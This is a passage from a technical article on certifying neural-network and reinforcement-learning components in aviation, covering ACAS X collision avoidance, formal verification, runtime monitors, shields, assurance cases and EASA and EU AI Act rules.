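No feasible amount of testing can show that a component fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can instead try to prove that a network never gives a certain output, or limit the harm its outputs can do in operation. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, is a good example of both because researchers have studied one of its early neural networks more closely than almost any other control network.

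### How ACAS X computes its advice

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It follows many hand-written rules, which assume that pilots respond in a standard way. Over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) say in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules did not allow that.

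ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. A computer calculates the table from a list of penalties and a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. A near mid-air collision has a very large penalty, and alerting the pilots or changing the advice has a small one. For every state, the computer finds the advice with the lowest expected total penalty. The method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet.

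A small invented version shows the calculation. A collision costs 100 and an alert costs 1. Without an alert, the aircraft stays at the same height relative to the intruder with a probability of 80%, and drifts one level up or down with a probability of 10% each. A climb moves all three outcomes up one level. One step before the aircraft meet, the costs are:

| Height relative to the intruder | No alert | Climb | Best choice |
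|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 80 | 1 + 10 = 11 | climb (or descend) |
| One level above | 10 | 1 | climb |
| Two levels above | 0 | 1 | no alert |

The computer then moves back another step and uses the lowest costs, 11, 1 and 0, as the costs of the next states. Two steps before the meeting, at the same level, a climb costs 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9, and no alert costs 9. The 2012 version needed as many as 10 million states, which a desktop computer could process in about ten minutes.

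The result is optimal only for the given penalties and model. If the penalty for an alert were 20 instead of 1, the best choice one level above the intruder would be to give no alert and accept a 10% chance of collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues also show a simplified version in which pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. It gives no alert in the last five seconds, because under that assumption none could help. The real model covers a range of delays.

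When positions are uncertain, ACAS X takes the weighted average of each option's score over the possible states and chooses the option with the highest average. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below. Climbing scores 0 if the intruder is below and −100 if it is above, descending scores the reverse, and levelling off scores −10 in both cases. Levelling off has the best average, although it is not the best advice in either case. The calculation therefore requires the score of every option in each state, not just the best option.

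### Tuning the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team adjusted the system's penalties over 15 months and nine versions. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite.

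The final version cut reversals by more than half and issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without any system, there would be about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. About 8 of those 15 would be new ones caused by the system's advice.

RL designers go through the same cycle of observing bad behaviour and editing a formula, and an auditor could not trace the penalty for a reversal to a requirement here either. The team did have unusually good test material, though, and ran the versions on more than 100,000 encounters recorded from real traffic and on millions of simulated ones. Standards bodies published requirements for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018 and for the drone version, ACAS Xu, in 2020.

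### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which makes its table much larger. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a table that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180, but that still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can store that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted to get below 120 megabytes for use on older hardware.

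Neural networks trained to reproduce the table's scores reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000. Ordinary training gave accurate scores but often the wrong advice, because the best and second-best options tend to have similar scores. The network agreed with the table's turn advice in only 72% to 74% of states. Penalising ranking mistakes more heavily during training raised this to between 90% and 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, perhaps because it smoothed out the jumps between table entries.

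Certification relies on being able to check every answer, which a program can do for a table because it has a finite number of entries. The compressed network instead calculates an answer for each combination of distance, angle and speed, so its answers could differ from the table's anywhere, including between the points where anyone has compared the two. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for checking such networks, points out that 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that no faulty answer exists.

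### Searching for a counterexample

Formal verification of a network starts with a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a forbidden output. A program called a verifier searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, engineers can replay this counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those nobody tested.

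Most of these networks are built from units that output max(0, z), which means they pass on a positive number z and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives a bound of 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier therefore considers positive and negative x separately. The second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, so y is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

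Splitting a ReLU unit into its active and inactive cases doubles the number of cases to check. Researchers divided the ACAS Xu task among 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, so checking every combination for one network could take 2³⁰⁰ cases. The *Reluplex* algorithm splits units only when necessary and rules out cases using bounds it has already derived. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

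One of the ten properties it checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. The input region is:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- direction to the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own, between 3.10 radians and π, so almost exactly opposite;
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second;
- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second.

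The network must never classify this situation as safe. These networks choose the advice with the lowest score, so "clear of conflict" must never score lowest. The table shows the results for this property and three others.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for all 42 networks checked, in about 8 hours |
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks in about 110 hours; no answer in time for 4 |
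| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample in the one network checked |

The counterexamples had different causes. In the 35 networks, the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. The last counterexample showed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. A verifier cannot distinguish a faulty property from a faulty network, so someone still has to know what the network should do.

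Verification has since become an organised field with its own annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using common formats for networks and properties. Network size remains the main limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes severe difficulties with both scale and specification in verifying large general-purpose models directly, and recommends proving properties of smaller components and of the interfaces between them.

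Even a much faster verifier would not solve the specification problem. The input region for ACAS Xu is five ranges of physical quantities, but nobody can write "every image of a runway in haze" as ranges of pixel values. For camera networks, verifiers therefore mostly prove narrower claims, such as that tiny changes to one particular image do not alter the answer.

### Proving that aircraft stay apart

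A correct answer may also come too late. In the property above, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn ACAS Xu can advise is three degrees per second, which would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If both aircraft are at the same height, they collide even though the network meets the requirement.

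Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore asked whether repeatedly following the networks' advice keeps two aircraft apart. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

Their method works backwards from the near collisions:

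1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups, by the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point, to see whether it would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Discard the states where it would not, and repeat from step 2 with the rest.
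5. Stop when no states remain, which proves that group safe, or when a path reaches back to a point where the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active.

The rounding makes the search finite, but the result applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. When Bak and Tran found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

They began with 1,267,200 groups and usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

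Random simulation could easily have missed most of this. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height, an average of 17 ended in a near collision, nearly all involving a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started with some vertical separation, the average was 0.07.

Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs when aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases, took about 32 minutes and applies only to the version with rounded inputs. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. Their results concern an early prototype, not the system in the published standard, but they show that proving a list of properties may establish little about whether a system achieves its purpose.

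### Safety nets

ACAS Xu is one of the few learned components that engineers can compare with a complete specification, because the original table gives the right advice for every point on its grid. A safety net uses the table to correct the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one each for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They trained the networks, ran them on every grid point and listed each point where the network was wrong, together with the right answer. In operation, the program rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the list, the program uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

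| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Answers the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the list of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point. If the network is poor, the list has to hold more corrections, which makes the system larger but no less accurate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this directly satisfies several of EASA's objectives, because checking every point replaces a statistical estimate of how well the network generalises.

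The guarantee does not cover errors from rounding inputs to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can misplace an intruder 20,000 feet away by nearly 1,600 feet. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues covered continuous regions between grid points, but only for aircraft at the same height and at one fixed pair of speeds. The new networks also output only the best advice, not the scores, so ACAS X cannot use them to compute the weighted average it needs when positions are uncertain.

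The memory saving is unclear because Christensen and colleagues compare their two simplified systems, which cover far fewer states, with a full ACAS X table, which needs 4 gigabytes. The horizontal system, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A list of the best advice at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and about 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets and would give identical advice. The researchers estimate that better storage could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Networks may save more on the full table, which has over a billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, but nobody has yet shown this.

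### Runtime assurance

Engineers cannot list a network's mistakes in advance without a complete table, so they use runtime assurance to limit the consequences. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a monitor that switches between them.

A hypothetical aircraft taxis at up to 10 metres per second under the control of a neural network. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and the time between checks and the time the brakes take to respond total at most one second. At full speed, the aircraft travels up to 10 metres during that delay and another 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking, so it needs up to 35 metres to stop.

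1. **Monitor:** every second, a separate program measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.
2. **Switching condition:** if the distance is about to fall below 35 metres, the program disconnects the network.
3. **Fallback:** a simple verified controller applies the brakes.
4. **Return:** the network regains control once the path is clear for at least 60 metres. The higher figure prevents the system from switching back and forth around the limit.

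The limit depends on what the fallback can do. A monitor that waited until 20 metres to intervene would detect the danger correctly but act too late. The fallback must be able to recover from every state in which the monitor leaves the network in control.

The best operational record for this kind of design comes from conventional software. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness or do not notice the ground approaching. The untrusted controller in this case is the human pilot. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant. Fighter Sweep reports that in one case a student pilot lost control at about 17,000 feet, and the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652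 knots.

Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin, quoted by Defence Blog, later put the total at ten pilots and nine aircraft saved.

These lives would almost certainly have been lost otherwise. If the test recoveries were independent, however, 1,670 successes rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560. That is good enough for a system that acts when a crash is otherwise seconds away, but it would not justify relying on the system every day to correct an unreliable controller.

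Tests with learned controllers have been much smaller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to balance a pendulum upright and to drive a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which a simple fallback controller could still restore balance, and switched to that controller at the edge of this region. For the rover, they set limits on quantities such as its distance from obstacles. The monitor and the network ran in isolated parts of the same computer, so a network that crashed or responded late could not disable the monitor. The fallback prevented failures in both experiments. Both machines are also easy to make safe, since the rover can stop and the pendulum can fall without hurting anyone.

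### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to individual actions of an RL agent. It blocks an unsafe action before the agent takes it, whereas constrained RL limits harm on average and learns from violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield in front of the agent, which gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, and a shield behind the agent, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both can operate during and after training.

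Safety has to be checked beyond the next step. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the allowed actions as those after which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. For example, a vehicle might be moving at two cells per step towards a line four cells ahead that it must not cross, and be able to change its speed by one at each step.

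| Action | Cells moved | Cells left | Cells needed to stop afterwards | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | blocks |
| Keep speed 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | allows |
| Brake to 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | allows |

Accelerating would not cross the line on this step, but it would make crossing it later unavoidable. A computer can find all such traps by starting with every non-failure state and removing each one from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until it can remove no more, and the removed states are the traps.

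The calculation requires a model of the environment. Suppose the surface is wet, and the brakes once fail to slow the vehicle. If the vehicle has kept its speed, as the shield allowed, it reaches the line at speed 2 and crosses it on the next step. Designers can include slipping in the model, but then there may be no action that is certain to be safe, and they have to choose how much risk the shield permits. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent that crosses a slippery grid next to lava, with shields set to different thresholds. Its software generates the model automatically from the simulator and computes the shield once, before training. This is convenient, but any error in the simulator carries over to the shield.

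Shielded training has another drawback if the shield is later removed, because an agent that has never taken a dangerous action has had no reason to learn to avoid it.

### Whether the learned component still needs trust

Runtime assurance with a perfect monitor and a perfect fallback would prevent every dangerous outcome, however unreliable the network was. But both the monitor and the fallback have weaknesses.

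The monitor needs a specification, which can itself be wrong. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, distinguish between validating a monitor (showing that it enforces the right rule) and verifying that its code implements the rule. They built a tool for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles, that proves each compiled monitor equivalent to its source. While developing it, they found several errors in the Copilot compiler, including one that made a function return 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0. The tool addresses such errors in the code, but it does not check whether the rule is right. The logic that kept the spoilers locked in Warsaw was also a simple guard against a dangerous action, and it worked as its designers had specified.

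The monitor also needs accurate information about the world. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positions, which an attacker can falsify. A monitor that relies on a learned component to detect obstacles will miss any obstacle that component misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design for cars that avoids this with a separate detector based on laser measurements. Engineers can prove that this detector finds any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, and calculate a safe maximum speed from that. The proof assumes that no sensor fails, that the brakes work and that obstacles do not move towards the car. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs could serve as monitors where no such proof is possible, but they miss some failures and raise many false alarms.

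A safe fallback may not exist. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot. Bak and Tran found cases where a slow aircraft collided with a fast intruder even though the system turned as soon as the intruder came within range. A verified controller that took over at that moment might have done no better. In air traffic control, the natural fallback is a human, who may receive many other problems at the same time.

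Finally, a cautious monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong. Holland and colleagues cite data showing that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly takes over once in 100,000 checks would do so about every 28 flight hours. A fleet that flies 1,000 hours a day would have about 36 needless interventions daily, each of which may surprise a pilot or create a conflict with other traffic.

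Bansal and colleagues show that reducing these interventions can increase the risk of an accident. The earlier design brakes for any obstacle that the network misses, even in the next lane. Their version lets the monitor use the network's estimate of the lanes, so that it brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane. They prove that this is as safe as before if obstacle detection alone fails. If lane detection fails too, the chance of an accident may be higher than in the earlier design, though no higher than without a monitor. The researchers treat the two functions as independent, but in their test system both came from the same driving model and used the same cameras and laser scanner, so bad input could plausibly affect both at once.

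How often the network needs rescuing therefore still matters. If the monitor and fallback fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed, the accident rates are:

| The network causes a dangerous situation | Resulting accidents |
|---|---|
| once in 100 hours | once in a million hours |
| once in 100,000 hours | once in a billion hours |

To reach one accident in a billion hours, developers would have to show that the network causes danger no more than once in 100,000 hours. That takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous situation, which is demanding but conceivable compared with three billion. The calculation is valid only if the network and the monitor fail independently. If one in a hundred of the network's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, such as incorrect position data that both use, the rate rises to about one accident in ten million hours, a hundred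 times the target.

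## Assembling the case for approval

A developer who relies on a monitored network has to combine test results for the network and the monitor with an argument that the two fail independently. An assurance case sets this out as a structure of claims, in which a main claim about safety rests on smaller ones and each of those rests on evidence. For a target of one accident in a billion hours, it might look like this:

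| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network causes a dangerous situation at most once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours of tests without one |
| The monitor and fallback fail at most once in the 10,000 times they are needed | 30,000 tests without a failure |
| The network and the monitor fail independently | analysis of the sensors, power and software they share |
| The tests resemble real operation | comparison of test conditions with the declared operational design domain (ODD) and recorded flights |

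If the tests support each of the first two rates with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90%. The other two claims depend on judgement. A reviewer who finds that the network and the monitor use the same position sensor could reject the whole case, even though both passed their tests.

Developers of conventional software rarely have to argue that their evidence is sufficient, because that argument is implicit in the objectives of DO-178C. The developer of a learned component has to supply the argument as well as the evidence.

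### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA replaces part of the conventional process with learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), identifies three descriptions as central to this approach. The concept of operations explains who will use the system and how, the operational domain gives the operating conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) gives those for the learned component in more detail.

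Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The table applies Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, to the "No Entry" sign detector described earlier.

| Stage | What the developer does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | sets limits on performance and conditions | for example, no more than 10% of images missed within the ODD |
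| 2. Data management | collects, labels, checks and divides the images | separate training, validation and test sets, traceable to the ODD |
| 3. Learning process management | chooses the type of network, the training algorithm and the measures of success | a documented training set-up |
| 4. Model training | trains candidate networks and compares them on the validation set | a trained model and a record of its training |
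| 5. Learning process verification | tests the chosen model on held-out and distorted images | evidence of generalisation and robustness |
| 6. Model implementation | converts the model for the aircraft's computer | the version that will run in service |
| 7. Inference model verification and integration | tests the converted model on that computer and connects it to the system | evidence that the conversion preserved the tested properties |
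| 8. Independent data and learning verification | has people outside the training team check how the data were managed | confirmation that the data were adequate |
| 9. Requirements verification | tests the component against the requirements from stage 1 | a result for every requirement |

The first five stages form the new V. Stages 6 to 9 are closer to conventional development, but stage 7 deals with an easily overlooked problem, the rounding of the model's weights when it is moved to the aircraft's computer. Training usually uses 32-bit numbers, but a small airborne computer may store each weight in only 8 bits. If the available values are 1/128 apart, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.7344. One such change hardly matters, but millions of them may make the model less accurate. Suppose a detector may miss at most 10% of images. If it misses 9.2% after training and 10.4% after conversion, it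 no longer meets the limit, even though the programmers have made no mistake.

The trace still does not reach the network's weights, so the claim that the detector works on new images rests on statistics.

While the formal rules are unfinished, EASA can apply Issue 02 to an individual project through a document called a certification review item, although the agency states that Issue 02 is not "definitive or detailed guidance".

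The process also fits RL poorly, because stage 2 requires a dataset that engineers can check before training. An RL agent produces its own data as it acts, and when its policy changes, it reaches different states and so produces different data. Engineers can check the simulator, the starting conditions and the reward beforehand, but not the experience that results.

### An assurance argument for an RL vehicle

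Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building an assurance case for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to RL as AMLAS-RL. Each stage of AMLAS-RL ends with an argument, built from a standard pattern and supported by that stage's evidence. If the evidence is inadequate, the developers return to an earlier stage.

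The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones, where it might damage its cargo. The positions of the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle are random. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 steps.

1. **Scoping:** the developers study the task and its hazards and write three safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The method assumes that these requirements are right and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.
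2. **Requirements for the learned component:** these usually need translating into terms an engineer can train for. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so they stay the same.
3. **Data management:** in place of a dataset, this stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Model learning:** the developers write the reward, train the policy and run 1,000 test missions. They record the reward formula in a development log, so that reviewers can examine it if the policy misbehaves.
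5. **Model verification:** the separate team tests the policy on 500 random missions and on 250 that start close to the obstacle. It also builds a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.
6. **Deployment:** engineers test the policy in the complete system and log the sequences of actions that lead to failures.

In the developers' own tests, the policy met the success and collision limits, and its average time in unsafe zones was below 20 steps. The separate team then obtained these results:

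| Requirement | Related term in the reward | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions | points for getting closer to the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| No more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | −0.1 for each step in a zone | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions | −10 for a collision | 5.4% | 7.6% |

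Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy fails the first two requirements when the vehicle starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3. The hidden plan exposed a weakness that the developers' own tests had missed. The vehicle never reached stage 6, so the example shows how the method rejects a policy but does not provide a finished case for approval.

#### The reward

The reward does not include the three requirements as the developers wrote them. It has no term for energy, and the training missions could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply would last. The points for approaching the goal add up to the total distance gained, whichever route the vehicle takes. Only the discounting of later rewards encourages it to arrive sooner.

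The reward also omits the limit of 20 steps. The penalty for the 21st step in an unsafe zone is 0.1 points, the same as for the first. The penalty for a collision equals that for 100 steps in an unsafe zone, a ratio that no requirement explains. A reviewer could accept this, because the method evaluates the policy by its behaviour and not by its reward. The verification tests must then check for everything the reward omits. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could satisfy all three requirements and still endanger the cargo.

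#### The simulator

Training, internal testing and verification all used the same simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, and the example assumes that it represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. In a real project, the method would require evidence that the simulator reproduces the physics accurately, covers the operating conditions and supplies the same kind of sensor readings as the real vehicle. The training plan would also have to make the agent visit important states often enough.

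None of the example's 6,750 test missions could reveal an error in the simulator. The separate team chooses its own tests but relies on the same simulator as the developers, so if the real wheels slip and the simulated ones do not, both teams' results will be wrong in the same way. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

#### What the numbers leave unproven

A success rate of 60.8% on 500 missions does not establish a true rate of at least 60%. The 95% lower limit is about 57%, and the team would have needed an observed rate of about 64% to establish 60%. Even the 5,000 missions behind the mathematical model, which gave 60.4%, only support a rate above 59%. The collision result is firmer, with an upper limit of about 7% for random starts. By the same reasoning, the 57.6% success rate near the obstacle could be due to chance, but the increase in time spent in unsafe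 zones is harder to dismiss as chance.

The average time in unsafe zones is also the wrong measure, since the requirement limits every mission to 20 steps there. Suppose four missions spend 5, 5, 5 and 47 steps in the zones. The average is 15.5, as in the random tests, but one of the four missions exceeds the limit. The team would have had to report how many missions did so.

The mathematical model adds less independent evidence than it may seem to. A program called PRISM calculates exact probabilities for the model, but the model's transition rates were estimated from the same simulator. The model also describes each state only by the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, so a vehicle driving straight at the obstacle and one driving away from it can be in the same state.

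The properties given to the program also contain an error. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, then uses them the other way round. As written, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the codes are swapped, so this is probably a misprint. Even so, a formal check only tests the property as written, so an assurance case needs evidence that a second person has read the property.

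### The rules in December 2026

No finished European rule or industry standard yet sets out how a developer can obtain approval for an RL component in an aircraft. The table lists the main documents.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | supervised and unsupervised learning that assists or cooperates with people | comments closed on 10 March 2026; responses still pending in September |
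| EASA's second proposal | application to each domain of aviation | still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds RL, symbolic AI and advanced automation | comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | supervised learning, frozen before operation, up to Level C | draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Report on RL and ED-324/ARP6983 | gaps that a later standard must fill | draft, due on 30 June 2027 |

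NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it also aims to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. The specifications cannot affect approvals until they are linked to existing aviation law, which the second proposal is meant to do. The EASA terms of reference list the rules that may change, including those on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic management, ground equipment and aerodromes. EASA had promised the second proposal for 2026, but it was not on the agency's consultation list by late July, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the agency's work continuing until 2027.

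EASA's (2026) announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The new issue also covers symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of rules and facts. The concept paper guides future rules but is not binding, so its treatment of RL gives developers an early indication of EASA's expectations but no route to approval.

Committees at EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE have been writing ED-324/ARP6983 together since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December for publication and lists a meeting on 7 December. The standard excludes any component whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It would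 still cover software one level more critical than Level D, the limit of the route that Dmitriev and colleagues found under DO-178C. Issue 2 of the standard is supposed to cover RL.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, favours starting with low-risk uses, and leaves the detailed requirements for later. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers freeze before operation, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI components with confidence.

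### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic systems, which already have their own approval process.

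Article 108 applies those requirements to aviation indirectly, by amending the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on aviation safety. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this obligation. A developer would therefore demonstrate compliance with aviation rules to an aviation authority, and would not need separate approval under the Act.

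The definition of "safety component" has since narrowed. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

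Under that wording, a tool that warns controllers of conflicts would be a safety component, and one that suggests fuel-saving headings probably would not. But a bad fuel-saving heading can also cause a conflict. Aviation safety assessment starts from the effects of a failure rather than the provider's purpose, so it could still require strong evidence for the second tool.

### What evidence should suffice

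The National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems attributes part of the difficulty to a gap between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. The researchers mostly try to improve average performance on benchmarks, while the engineers look for the rare failures that cause harm in a complete system. The unsafe-zone figure in the York example has this problem because it is an average used in place of a limit on every mission. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same test result provides any evidence about safety.

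#### Full traceability

The strictest position is to keep DO-178C's full trace from requirements to code for Level C and above. The main evidence for this position is the safety record of aircraft built this way. A trace also exposes unrequested functions more reliably than test scores can.

No large neural network can comply with the requirement-driven framework. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls the framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. Insisting on it would in effect ban learned components from important functions, including those with no conventional alternative. Exceptions such as the safety nets for collision avoidance need a complete table of correct answers.

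#### Bounded uncertainty

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 03, which takes a different approach. The agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and asks developers to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds. The declared domain serves as a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor can confirm that an output arose under conditions the developer declared and tested, but not which requirement produced it.

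A system can still produce a wrong output inside its declared domain. The Uber vehicle in Tempe was within all its declared limits when it killed a pedestrian. Staying inside the domain is therefore only as good a proxy for correctness as the performance evidence collected there, and that evidence becomes harder to collect as the consequences of failure grow. A large test programme, mostly in simulation, could support the failure rate tolerated at Level C, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. Testing alone cannot support the rates for Levels B and A, which also need a proof, a monitor or some other source of confidence. The stated reason for the Level C limit in ED-324/ARP6983 is to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, but the amount of testing required leads to much the same limit. Bounded uncertainty is a reasonable standard when the consequences are moderate, but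 when they are severe the developer has to find a design whose safety does not depend entirely on the learned component.

#### Credit for a net safety benefit

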